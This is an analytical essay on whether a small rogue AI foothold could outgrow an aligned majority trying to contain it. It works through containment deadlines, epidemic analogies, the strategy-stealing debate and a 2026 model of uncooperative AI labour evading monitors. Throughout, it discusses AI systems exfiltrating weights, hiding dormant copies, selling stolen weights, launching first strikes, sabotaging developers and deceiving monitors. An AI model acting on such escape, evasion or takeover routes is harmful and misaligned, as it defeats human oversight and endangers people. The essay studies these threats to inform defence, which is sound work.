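# Whether a Small Rogue AI Foothold Can Outgrow an Aligned Majority's Efforts to Contain It

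## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users never intended, and that runs where nobody with authority over it can switch it off. An AI model is a set of files, called its "weights", that can run on any suitable hardware. A system that copied its weights to outside machines, or secretly took over machines inside the company that built it, could keep working after its owners had shut down the original. Researchers call the severe cases "loss of control". The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for situations in which "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts.

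A rogue AI would probably begin with very little, perhaps some rented servers, some stolen money and a few passwords. It would face governments, companies, security teams and all the AI systems that still do what people want, which together would hold nearly all of the world's computing power and wealth. Could it still grow until they can no longer stop it?

A *rogue foothold* is a small stock of resources (computing power, money, machines, access to other people's systems) that a misaligned AI system controls outside human authority. The *aligned majority* consists of the people, institutions and AI systems that hold most resources and would want the foothold removed, though many will not know it exists and most will be busy with something else. A side's *share* is its resources as a fraction of the total. Share and size can move in opposite directions. If the majority doubles its resources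 every year and the foothold doubles every eighteen months, then after nine years the foothold is 64 times its original size, but its size relative to the majority is an eighth of what it was.

### What counts as containment

Containment can mean elimination or suppression. Under elimination, the rogue side has no working copies, money or machines left. Under suppression, it keeps some, but the majority holds its share low indefinitely.

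Public health makes the same distinction in finer steps. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists five: control, elimination of disease, elimination of infections, eradication and extinction. A country that has eliminated an infection must keep watching for it, because it can return from abroad; the work can stop only after worldwide eradication. Extinction may be impossible for software, because a copy of the weights on an offline disk needs no host and does not age. Even a majority that had cleared every running copy would therefore have to stay alert.

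Gruetzemacher uses "containment" for the lower standard, under which an AI system may survive as long as it cannot operate freely, and treats "threat neutralization" as a separate step. If the authorities reconnect networks and reopen data centres before neutralising the threat, they restore the conditions in which it grew, and an adversarial system might have left dormant clones on scattered devices to reactivate when that happens.

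Suppression works only if it keeps the rogue AI's share safely below the size at which the removal effort would fail. That size depends on how the rogue AI grows.

### How long a small share takes to catch up

Suppose the rogue side starts with resources $X$ and the majority with $A$, and each grows at a constant percentage rate, $g_X$ and $g_A$. After a time $t$ they hold $Xe^{g_X t}$ and $Ae^{g_A t}$. Setting these equal and solving for $t$ gives the overtaking time:

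$$T = \frac{\ln(A/X)}{g_X - g_A}$$

The denominator is the *growth differential*, the rogue side's growth rate minus the majority's. The rogue share rises only while the differential is positive. It stays constant at zero and falls below zero, so in either case the rogue side never overtakes the majority. Growth rates are often easier to think about as *doubling times*. A quantity that doubles every $d$ months grows at a rate of $\ln 2/d$, or about $0.69/d$, per month.

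A foothold with 0.1% of the total faces a majority 999 times its size. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the foothold needs about ten doublings relative to the majority to draw level. If the majority doubles every year and the foothold every six months, the foothold gains one relative doubling a year and reaches parity in about ten years. If the foothold doubles every three months, it gains three a year and reaches parity in about 3.3 years. These rates are fast for both sides. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the recent doubling time of national economies at roughly 30 years. If the majority hardly grew and the foothold doubled every month, parity would take about ten months.

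The number of doublings a foothold needs to catch up with the majority depends only on the logarithm of its starting share, so a tiny share offers less protection than intuition suggests. A foothold of 0.0001% is a thousand times smaller than one of 0.1% but needs only twice as many doublings. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the long run with two investors who start with $50 each, one tripling the money every year and the other doubling it. The ratio of the faster investor's wealth to the slower one's grows by half each year, and after ten years the faster investor has about 98% of the combined wealth.

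Small changes in the growth differential can greatly change the time to parity, and loose wording can hide them. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu imagines an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's capital, and achieves "a 2x higher yearly growth rate". Xu says the employee would reach parity in 13 years. That is right if the employee's capital doubles relative to the fund's every year, since 10,000 is a little over thirteen doublings. If the phrase means that the employee earns 10% a year while the fund earns 5%, parity takes nearly 200 years.

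Xu's main point concerns the other input, the starting share. The employee also leaves with knowledge of the fund's trading strategies, so the employee's true share of the fund's value might be closer to 10% than to 0.01%. A rogue AI system similarly has its own weights, which a rival company might buy. Xu estimates that the weights of a system that cost a trillion dollars to train would sell for $50 billion to $1.5 trillion, though the stated assumptions give an upper figure of about $750 billion. Raising the starting share from 0.01% to 10% removes ten of the thirteen doublings, but only if the rogue system finds a buyer. Xu concedes that the law against pirated intellectual property and distrust of a rogue AI would both reduce what the buyer could earn. Until the weights are sold, the servers and money the system already has are the better measure of $X$.

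### Removal that keeps pace, and removal that cannot

Members of the majority would delete copies, freeze accounts and seize machines, but the overtaking time leaves this out and accounts only for the majority's growth. How that removal scales with the foothold's size determines the outcome.

*Proportional containment* removes the same fraction of the foothold each month, whatever its size. An automatic security update comes close to this, since it cleans twice as many machines when twice as many carry the rogue software. If the foothold would grow at rate $g$ without removal, and removal happens at rate $c$, its net growth rate is $g - c$, so it shrinks whenever $c$ exceeds $g$. To shrink a foothold that would double every month without removal, containment must remove machines fast enough to halve the foothold in less than a month if growth stopped.

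The *detection lag*, the time from the start of the foothold to the start of an effective response, adds damage without changing which side wins, unless it is so long that the foothold has wrecked the means of removal. If the same foothold runs for six months, it grows 64-fold. If removal then proceeds at twice the foothold's growth rate, the foothold halves every month and returns to its original size after six more months. Each extra month of lag roughly doubles the added damage.

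Under *capacity-limited containment*, the majority can remove only up to a fixed amount of rogue resources per month, because investigators, courts and forensic engineers can handle only so much work at a time. A team that can clear a hundred servers a week clears a hundred whether the rogue system runs on two hundred or two hundred thousand. Let $A$ be the majority's resources, $m$ the *mobilised fraction* of them used to find and remove the foothold, and $k$ the amount of rogue resources that each mobilised unit can remove per month. Total removal is at most $kmA$ per month.

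A foothold that began at $X_0$ and has grown undisturbed for a time $L$ has size $X_0e^{gL}$ and adds $gX_0e^{gL}$ per month. The response gains ground only if it can remove more than that. Setting growth equal to maximum removal and solving for $L$ gives the latest moment at which the response can start and still succeed:

$$L^* = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{k\,m\,A}{g\,X_0}$$

Suppose the majority has constant resources of 1, and the foothold starts at 0.0001 (0.01%) and doubles every month. Let $k$ equal 1, so that each mobilised unit removes one rogue unit a month. If the majority mobilises 1% of its resources, it must start within about 7.2 months to contain the foothold. If it mobilises 10%, it has about 10.5 months. Mobilising ten times as much therefore gives it 3.3 more doublings, or 3.3 months, in which to start.

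Responding a month before or after the 7.2-month deadline changes the outcome. At the deadline, the foothold has reached about 1.4% of the majority's size. A 1% response that begins one month earlier faces a foothold half that large and clears it within a month. If the same response begins one month later, the foothold is twice as large. The response slows its growth at first, but the rogue side draws level with the majority about six months afterwards. A late majority can still recover by raising $m$. With 10% mobilised, the foothold would have to reach about 14% of the majority's size before it escaped. Letting the majority grow as well changes the deadline only slightly. The difference between the two growth rates replaces $g$ in the formula, and a majority that doubled yearly would have 8.0 months instead of 7.2.

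Real responses usually grow in proportion to the foothold while it is small, then reach a capacity limit once it is large. Researchers have studied this changeover using models of contact tracing in the Covid-19 pandemic. The central quantity in these models is the *reproduction number*, the average number of new cases (or copies, or infected machines) that each existing one produces, which must exceed one for growth. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, simulated a country of 80 million people whose health authorities could trace only a limited number of cases a day. They then added 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within one week, as when holidaymakers come home. The epidemic stayed under control when tracing worked up to 718 observed cases a day, but the same infections caused it to accelerate when the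 limit was 470.

Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, also found an abrupt threshold, using a different approach. They simulated ten million people with at most 1,000 tests a day. When each case would infect 2.3 others without countermeasures, testing and quarantine brought the effective reproduction number just below one and the outbreak died out. At 2.7, the same measures left that number slightly above one. The two outbreaks looked much alike until the slowly growing one used up the available tests. Cases then went undetected for longer, and growth sped up. Just past the threshold, near 2.5, the total number infected jumped from almost nobody to about half the population. Raising the number of tests tenfold left the main features unchanged.

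Once removal has hit its ceiling, the foothold's net growth rate is $g - kmA/X$, which rises with the foothold's size, $X$. Slow early growth under an active response is therefore poor evidence that the response is working. *Analysis of an SEIR Epidemic Model with Saturated Incidence* adds that a reproduction number below one does not guarantee eradication where treatment capacity is low, so an effort that would eliminate a small outbreak can fail against a large one.

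Repeated escapes also use up containment capacity. In simulations by Contreras and colleagues, contact tracing could handle a single influx of about 3,300 cases, but the second overwhelmed it when influxes came every six weeks, and the third did when they came every three months. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* models tracing as a queue. A hundred teams that each need two days per case can handle fifty new cases a day, and the system flips from contained to uncontained at around that rate. The AI equivalent would be a steady trickle of new footholds, each easy to remove.

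Some of the parameters in these epidemic models are assumed, and a rogue AI differs from a virus. It could study the people tracing it, which a virus can't do. An epidemic also runs short of people to infect, while a rogue system could keep buying new hardware. The only result that carries over is that steady growth exhausts any fixed capacity.

### Growth rate, mobilisation and lag together

The table gives the latest successful start, in months, for the same foothold of 0.01% and the same $k$ of 1.

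| Foothold doubles every | 0.1% mobilised | 1% mobilised | 10% mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| half month | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| month | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| three months | 16.3 | 26.3 | 36.2 |

A six-month detection lag can be judged only alongside the foothold's growth rate, $g$, and the fraction of its resources that the majority mobilises, $m$. If the foothold doubles every three months, the lag is harmless even when the majority mobilises only a thousandth of its resources. The same lag is fatal if the foothold doubles every half month, even when the majority mobilises a tenth. A large mobilised fraction also means little without the other two figures, because $m$ appears only inside the logarithm, while $g$ also divides the whole expression. Halving the growth rate more than doubles the time available, whereas doubling the mobilised fraction adds only one month if the foothold doubles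 monthly.

A published model of contact tracing shows the same weak return to added capacity. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, simulated outbreaks took an average of 13.9 days to fill a system that could observe 800 people in self-isolation and 22.5 days to fill one that could observe 8,000, so ten times the capacity added less than nine days. About a fifth of the outbreaks never reached the 800-person limit.

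With monthly doubling, a majority that mobilises less than about 0.007% of its resources loses ground to this foothold from the first day, however fast its detection is. This minimum assumes that each mobilised unit removes an equal amount of the rogue system's resources. If the rogue system hides well and each unit removes only a hundredth as much, the minimum rises to 0.7%. The hardest quantity in the formula to guess in advance is probably $k$, and a tenfold error in it moves the deadline as far as a tenfold error in $m$.

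### What the formulas leave out

Assuming constant growth rates simplifies the arithmetic, but growth may depend on size. *Returns to scale* are increasing if larger actors grow faster, which favours whoever starts ahead, and diminishing if larger actors grow more slowly. A foothold may also fail before this arithmetic applies. In ecology, *invasion when rare* is the ability of a type to increase from very small numbers in a population dominated by another type. An *Allee effect* is a disadvantage of small numbers which, when strong, makes a population shrink below a critical size and grow above it. The majority's growth rate may also respond to the rogue side's. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is the claim that a majority can use its larger resources to do whatever a minority can do to gain influence. If it held in full, the growth differential could not stay positive for long.

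Average growth rates can mislead when growth includes setbacks. A foothold that doubles every month for ten months and then loses 99.9% of its resources in a single purge is back almost where it started, although it grew in ten months out of eleven. The formulas should therefore use the compounded growth rate, with purges included. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds a formal model on this point. Its "self-directed" AI instances put all their resources into replication, while aligned ones spend some on serving people and so multiply more slowly in normal times. But instances that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and if people preferentially restore those that helped them, aligned instances can have the higher compounded growth rate. This advantage disappears if people misjudge which systems are aligned, or if AI systems learn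 to restore themselves. It can also disappear if the AI population outgrows people's limited capacity to restore it, which is the capacity ceiling problem again. The model covers competition among AI lineages over many generations rather than a hunt for one escaped system, so it is more relevant to which side grows faster in the long run than to any deadline.

A *jump* is a sudden large gain from one successful act, as opposed to gradual compounding. A single theft that multiplied a foothold's resources a thousandfold would equal about ten doublings in a day, so a majority that thought it had seven months to act might already be too late.

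The formulas' most serious omission is that a rogue system might not need to grow at all. They treat resources as a single quantity that each side holds securely and increases by reinvestment. Real resources are open to sabotage and deception, and an AI system with 0.1% of the world's computing power would have no reason to wait for parity if it could disable electricity grids, release a pathogen or send false orders to a military. The majority also has drastic options. Gruetzemacher's scale of responses to an adversarial system starts with targeted isolation, moves through network shutdowns and denial of computing hardware, and ends with cutting off power and production while accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Such measures can stop a foothold that ordinary removal can no longer contain, but they shrink $A$ along with $X$.

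## The argument that a majority keeps its share

A foothold catches up with the majority only if it grows faster for long enough, and there is a well-known argument that it should not be able to. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group pursues influence as effectively as the AI does. Since all hundred players are equally large and equally effective, each should expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, and the human groups together should expect to keep 99%. Christiano takes the derivation from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption that every group can match the AI.

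If the premise holds, the growth differential is zero, which is also the baseline in a 2026 model of AI labour. In his summary of the argument below Christiano's post, Rohin Shah points out that humans could also coordinate to shut unaligned systems down. If they did, the rogue share would fall below 1%.

Splitting the majority into 99 groups deals with diminishing returns to scale. If small actors grow faster than large ones, perhaps because the best opportunities are small, the majority can act as many small groups. If returns are increasing, it can act as one group and outgrow the foothold.

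The 99% is an average over possible outcomes. It is the same whether the rogue side always keeps exactly 1% or has a 1% chance of winning everything. In the winner-takes-all case, about 70 independent footholds of that size would make total loss more likely than not. The derivation also assumes a fixed total, which is what "unit-sum" means. Christiano defends this assumption for the very long run, arguing that the total depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence, but he makes an exception for extinction.

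### An equally good strategy, or a copied one

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as though moving second, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof shows that the first player can always do at least as well as the second, but not how. A player who just copied the opponent's moves would always be one move behind and could easily lose.

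Christiano's assumption is likewise a claim about which strategies exist. Defenders need a way of finding plans that works as well as the rogue AI's own. They do not have to watch the rogue AI and copy it, which would be hopeless if it were hidden. The plans must also bring "flexible" influence, which people can use later, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Making money easily meets this requirement. Christiano notes that an aligned AI could follow an unaligned AI's plan exactly and put the proceeds in a different bank account. His example of a plan that might not transfer is a manoeuvre in a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values, in which case the majority might have to replace the parliament.

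Christiano argued in the discussion that if users expected their rivals' resources to prove more useful than their own, they would think an aligned AI did better by gathering the same resources. Wei Dai responded with a chess analogy. A person playing against a superhuman AI can see that it is getting into better positions, but can do nothing about it except let their own AI choose every move. Dai thinks this tension is fundamental, because an AI that defers to its user's judgement is limited by that judgement, while an unaligned AI is not.

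Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption and calls it a plausible default. The 23 readers who answered an informal poll attached to the post were more doubtful. Their median probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on was 28%.

### The failures Christiano lists

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some would let the rogue side grow faster, some would weaken the majority, and some would make growth irrelevant.

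The rogue side might grow faster because people consume much of what they earn, while an AI system that cares only about the far future can reinvest everything. If both sides earn 10% a year and people consume half of their earnings, a rogue AI that starts with 1% of the resources catches up after about 99 years. If both sides earn 100% a year, it catches up after about 16. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside a fixed stock for the long run and reinvest all its returns. For example, if they set aside a tenth of what they have, the AI holds about 9% of the resources invested for the long run instead of 1%, and its share stays at that level. But if people keep consuming half their returns every year, the AI's advantage compounds.

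The rogue side could also move faster if it is more reckless or more unified. An actor that doesn't care about accidents can skip precautions. Christiano thinks this matters little, because a deliberate attempt to kill everyone is a more likely route to extinction than an accident. Copies of one AI system might cooperate more easily than 99 human groups. Christiano expects groups with different aims to reach efficient bargains eventually, but Dai doubts that coordination is so easy.

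Christiano thinks the most important failure on the list is that people may be able to build powerful AI systems but not make them pursue human aims. The majority then can't use most of its computing power for its own ends, and building a really smart AI helps only people who want what such systems happen to want. Institutions can fail in a similar way if organisations that chase short-term metrics outcompete those that serve their members. Christiano also worries that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. That would be worse than slower growth, because it moves resources directly from one side to the other. He is less troubled by the drift of human values between generations, which changes what the majority wants without giving a rogue AI more resources.

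Growth becomes irrelevant if the rogue side can exploit human weakness. People have to stay alive, so an AI that does not need them could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they depend on. Christiano grants that machines may be the more vulnerable side, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. If an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants," an attacker can also subvert it by changing Paul's mind. As an extreme remedy, Christiano suggests storing humans and reviving them later, though he thinks this will almost certainly be unnecessary.

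Shah accepts the conclusion if people have solved alignment, hold 99% of resources, and are not fighting among themselves. He is less sure how the world would reach that position. He usually worries about futures in which people deploy unaligned systems without solving alignment, and he expects those systems to end up with most of the resources. The argument therefore gives little reason for comfort about AI in general, because it applies to a stray failure in a world where most AI systems do what people want.

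### Whether resources can be added up

Even in that world, Donald Hobson's objection to Xu's essay on stolen model weights still applies: resources are not a single quantity. He imagines an AI system that sends one well-crafted message and gets a military to fire its nuclear weapons at the AI's chosen targets, while the commanders think the idea was theirs. World domination might also go to whoever first builds self-replicating nanotechnology, which might need only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment.

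Daniel Kokotajlo supports Hobson with the cases of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. He argues that one conqueror might just have been lucky, but three from the same small region in the same generation suggest that a few people with the right advantages can defeat very many. However, these cases are consistent with the strategy-stealing argument, which assumes that the majority can copy the minority's methods. The Aztecs and the Inca could not, because they had no steel weapons, horses or immunity to smallpox and could not acquire them during a campaign. A majority whose own AI systems are as capable as the rogue one could use hacking and deception against the rogue system's servers and accounts.

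Hobson's objection is stronger where a method works against only one side. The rogue AI could misdirect the majority's arsenal or infect its population, but it has no arsenal or population of its own for the majority to target. Kokotajlo adds that the AI could kill important safety researchers, break a widely used form of encryption, or cause a global catastrophe that removed the majority's advantage.

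He also raises the possibility that the developer's own copy of the escaped model might refuse to work or quietly undermine the company's plans. Ownership records would not show this. Suppose the majority owns 99% of the world's computing power, but the same model runs on a third of it and every copy sides with the one that escaped. The majority then effectively starts with 66%, and the rogue side with 34%.

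A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, argues that a single AI agent could control the world only if it were better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial. The commenter thinks this extremely unlikely because specialists gain so much from dividing up the work. That is a good reason to doubt that one system could win an open economic contest, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could succeed in a single attack, because the attacker chooses which specialists to face.

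### The stolen model as starting capital

A rogue AI could raise far more money by selling its own weights than it has in the bank. Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, compares the price of those weights with the resources of a developer that starts with 100 to 1,000,000 times as much as the escaped system, a lead of roughly 7 to 20 doublings.

Xu estimates the value of a model's weights from what investors would spend to train it. If investors foresee how valuable the model will be, they bid up the cost of chips and researchers until a training run returns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. Training cost is then a rough guide to what the weights are worth. Once AI does most economic work, the market for these models will be a large part of the world economy, and the weights will be correspondingly valuable.

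Suppose the escaped system begins with $10 million and its developer is worth a trillion dollars. The system would have to double its money nearly 17 times to match the developer. If it sold its weights for $50 billion, the bottom of Xu's range, it would need a little over four doublings. If a secret sale brought only a twentieth of that, it would need about nine. Even the poor sale would therefore close almost half the gap with the developer, counted in doublings, though the developer is only one part of the majority.

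Even the discounted price may be too high. Ben Pace pointed out in reply to Xu that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, since each firm can undercut the other until prices reach the cost of production. Xu agreed that in theory this cost is very low for software, but had looked for data on the question and found none. The weights also lose value when rivals train an equally good model, so the system must sell quickly, and every approach to a buyer risks exposure. However, the seller keeps its copies after a sale, and a buyer who runs the model installs another copy inside a legitimate company.

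Another commenter, Hoagy, suggests that the system might do better by attracting other people's capital. The big passive investment funds came to manage trillions of dollars with only small advantages in price. An AI system trading through a front company could in principle gather clients' money much faster than it could compound its own. It would control that money only until the clients withdrew it or a regulator stepped in.

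### Striking first

Suppose a rogue AI hides, prepares an attack such as an engineered pathogen, and releases it without warning. The majority's equivalent strategy is to destroy the rogue AI first. With 99% of resources, it could easily do so if it knew the rogue AI existed, but it does not. After the attack, it is too late to copy the rogue AI's strategy. Christiano's hundred players were interchangeable, but here one player can see the other 99 while staying hidden from them. One critic of the argument thinks that 0.25% of the world's resources would give the attacker a high chance of victory, but offers no calculation. The attacker needs only enough resources to carry out the attack, and that amount may not depend on how large a share anyone holds.

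Defence can be a much larger job than attack. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI system guarding a house. An attacker might cut off the power or destroy the system's processor with a laser from a distance, so the system would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The critique objects that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario implies cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world with such medicine should be harder to infect than today's. This is a good answer to a slow build-up, but it is weaker if the attack comes before the new defences have reached most people. The critique also concedes that many of its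 countermeasures may seem unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline.

Killing everybody would also be difficult. A RAND Corporation scientist writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that human extinction is a less tangible concern than pandemics or nuclear war, and the subtitle states that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". The article still concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. But a first strike can succeed without killing everyone if it halts the majority's search long enough for the foothold to grow too large to contain.

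The majority's best hope may be that rogue systems attack too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system expecting deletion might attempt a takeover despite poor odds, since waiting would mean certain defeat. A system might also attack early because it is overconfident or misunderstands its position. Most such attempts would fail, and each failure would warn the majority that it had an opponent. The first-strike objection therefore applies most strongly to a system that is patient and well informed.

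### Defenders who must obey the law

A majority that knows about the foothold may still hold back from removing it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that AI systems that follow human instructions act for people and companies, who are liable for what the systems do. A defensive AI could not lawfully break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue copy, and if it did, the public might turn against it.

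Having to act legally restricts particular methods more than it restricts the majority as a whole. The law also gives the majority powers that the rogue AI lacks. Courts can freeze accounts, police can seize servers, and, as Kokotajlo notes, the developer may be able to call on the government for a military strike. Legitimate systems can trade openly, while a rogue AI has to put effort into hiding and loses business when people discover what it is. The main disadvantage of acting legally is delay. Waiting two weeks for a warrant hardly matters if the foothold doubles every three months, but a foothold that doubles every half month will double again in that time.

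Distrust may harm the majority's defence more than the law does. People who have just watched one AI system go rogue have reason to doubt the others, including those they need to search for it. Majorities usually commit only a small part of their resources to defence, and a frightened majority might withdraw the most capable part of that, its AI systems.

### Whether stopping one rogue AI means empowering others

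In a scenario exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very intelligent system was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every other AI system that might have competed with it. Afterwards they largely agreed that they had lost. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a similar exercise, in which a dozen people took roles such as the US president or the rogue AI. Such games show what their players found plausible, but they cannot establish that a superhuman system could run on a few hidden computers, let alone expand from them.

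The exercise featured in a 2026 forum discussion of whether a single rogue superintelligence could destroy humanity. A rogue system facing only humans might wait and turn them against one another. It might lose to other AI systems, but perhaps only if people let those systems run the whole defence at superhuman speed. People might then have to keep building and empowering stronger AI indefinitely, in case a rogue system was still hiding. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks nobody could stop a rogue AI already on the loose "unless we can track down or contain all the copies". After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026, he called on people to demand proof from the company that no copy was running elsewhere. In a commentary for Fortune, Krueger (2026) argues that the public cannot rely on AI companies for protection and must demand it from them and from the government.

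A shutdown removes defenders, but it also removes hardware that a foothold could use to grow. In the earlier example, the foothold starts at 0.01% and doubles monthly, 1% of the majority is mobilised, and the deadline is 7.2 months. If switching off friendly AI makes each mobilised unit a tenth as effective, the deadline falls to 3.9 months. If the shutdown also leaves so little hardware to rent or hijack that the foothold doubles only every three months, the deadline rises to 16.3 months. In that case the shutdown helps while it lasts, but the danger returns when the servers come back on.

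Keeping friendly AI under close human control would reduce the time a majority has to contain a foothold, and the same formula can estimate by how much. If people insisted on approving every step, and this made their systems ten times less effective at removal, the majority would lose the same 3.3 months against a foothold that doubles monthly. It could still contain the foothold if it detected it in the first few months. Against a foothold that doubles every half month, it would lose 1.7 of the 3.1 months it had to begin with. Wei Dai's chess player is in a worse position than either majority, because in chess a larger bank balance does not make up for weaker moves. Whether a majority has to hand over control to its AI therefore depends on how early it starts and how far its greater numbers can make up for slower decisions.

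## A 2026 model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

The formula for the overtaking time assumes that one system escapes once and then grows from what it has. A majority that uses AI to build more AI might also keep producing misaligned systems by accident. In 2026 the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this problem, written mainly by David Johnston. Johnston divides the AI labour that builds further AI into a cooperative pool, which starts with 95% of the labour, and an uncooperative pool, which starts with 5%. Cooperative labour tends to produce systems that accept oversight, while uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that resist it, and both kinds of system pass their tendency on to the systems they build.

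The uncooperative pool works on the developers' own computers and has no money or machines of its own, so it is not strictly a rogue foothold. It consists of behaviour rather than particular systems, so an AI model that undermines oversight in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its work to the pool. The pool can gain influence over the next generation of AI, including the systems that the majority would use to find an outside foothold.

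### The clock and the equation

Johnston measures time by the growth of automation. One unit passes each time AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.72, or 1.44 doublings. The speed of AI progress affects both pools equally, so it cancels out of the equation for their shares. A fast takeoff therefore follows the same path as a slow one in less time. To convert the results into dates, EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months, though its evidence would support any figure from three to seven.

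Human labour stays constant in the model, at five times the initial amount of AI labour. This ratio is based on EleutherAI's estimate that AI assistance currently speeds up developers by about 20%. AI labour catches up after about 2.3 doublings, or roughly a year.

Let $q_u$, $q_c$ and $q_h$ be uncooperative AI labour, cooperative AI labour and human labour, each divided by total AI labour. The uncooperative share then changes at the rate

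$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{(1-O_{\mathrm{fix}})\,(k_{uu}q_u + k_{cu}q_c + k_{hu}q_h)}{F} - q_u\right)$$

The fraction is the uncooperative part of all newly produced labour. If it is larger than $q_u$, the present share, $q_u$ rises towards it. The constant $\gamma$, set at 1.75, reflects how quickly new AI models replace old ones. It affects how fast $q_u$ changes but not the value it approaches.

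The term $k_{uu}q_u$ is self-propagation, the uncooperative labour that existing uncooperative labour produces. Uncooperative AIs may deliberately shape the training of their successors, or the successors may inherit their data and tools. Cooperative labour reproduces at a rate of 1, and EleutherAI's central value for $k_{uu}$ is also 1, so neither pool has an advantage. Johnston justifies this partly by the strategy-stealing assumption.

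The terms $k_{cu}q_c$ and $k_{hu}q_h$ represent *leakage*, the uncooperative AI that cooperative systems and people produce by accident, for example by overlooking a flaw in the training. EleutherAI sets both coefficients at 0.062, so about 6% of well-meant effort produces uncooperative AI instead. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, since careless work rarely makes a system more cooperative.

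The factor $1-O_{\mathrm{fix}}$ is the fraction of uncooperative production that repair fails to stop, and $F$ is total production. Developers can retrain a misbehaving system, which makes its labour cooperative, or block its output, which destroys the work. EleutherAI assumes that 70% of the labour developers stop is lost, so repair slightly reduces $F$.

### Observed and fixed misbehaviour

Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have observed, and they don't fix all of it at once. Johnston therefore tracks a stock $b$ of misbehaviour that they have documented but not fixed, a stock $s$ that they have fixed, and a stock $e$ of evasion, meaning everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight. These determine two fractions:

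$$O_{\mathrm{obs}} = \frac{b+s}{b+s+e} \qquad O_{\mathrm{fix}} = \frac{s}{b+s+e}$$

People and cooperative AI add to $b$ by building better monitoring, and problems move from $b$ to $s$ at a rate $\rho$. Evasion grows partly because uncooperative AI works on hiding, and EleutherAI assumes uncooperative AI is twice as productive at this as cooperative AI is at monitoring. Evasion also grows because larger and more complicated systems are harder to check, even when nothing is trying to hide. All three stocks are measured relative to total AI labour, so monitoring tools that nobody extends count for half as much each time total AI labour doubles.

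In the central case, developers observe half of all uncooperative behaviour and have fixed 56% of what they observe, so only 28% of the total is under control.

The evidence for the fix rate is stronger than the evidence for the starting share. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of its models' production traffic, with the lower rate in a newer model. Google DeepMind's audits caught Gemini models sabotaging 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but less than 1% when the scenarios were more natural. From these figures EleutherAI takes an observed rate of 2.5%. Nobody has measured what fraction of real misbehaviour monitors catch, and in experiments it ranges from about 30% to 90%. Assuming they catch 50% gives a true rate of 5%, which is used as the starting share. The fix rate is based on five of Anthropic's published model reports, in which scores for known kinds of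 misbehaviour halved about every four months. EleutherAI then chose the leakage rate that would hold the share steady at 5% today.

### Why steady leakage prevents elimination

Suppose that human labour has become negligible, neither pool propagates better than the other, and repair destroys no work. The share stops changing when

$$\frac{q_u}{1-q_u} = k_{cu}\,\frac{1-O_{\mathrm{fix}}}{O_{\mathrm{fix}}}$$

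The right-hand side is zero only if leakage is zero or developers fix everything. If developers removed all uncooperative labour at once, the cooperative pool would keep leaking and the uncooperative share would return to the same level. Proportional containment cannot eliminate the foothold here, though it would eliminate one that grew no faster than the majority. It removes less labour as the uncooperative pool shrinks, while leakage continues at almost the same rate.

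With leakage at 0.062 and 28% of misbehaviour fixed, the formula gives an uncooperative share of about 14%, but the central run of the full model settles at about 25%. As the uncooperative pool grows, it produces more evasion, so only about 19% of misbehaviour is fixed. Repair also destroys some work, which shrinks the total and makes the uncooperative part a larger share of what remains.

Leakage also makes a small advantage in propagation much more dangerous. In EleutherAI's equations, without leakage, a very rare uncooperative pool would have to propagate nearly 40% better than cooperative labour to spread at all, because repair removes 28% of what the pool produces. With leakage, an advantage of about 4% is enough for a complete takeover. Accidents keep the pool large enough to weaken monitoring, which lets the pool propagate more freely. Repeated introductions can similarly help an invasive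 species grow past a critical size.

### Results

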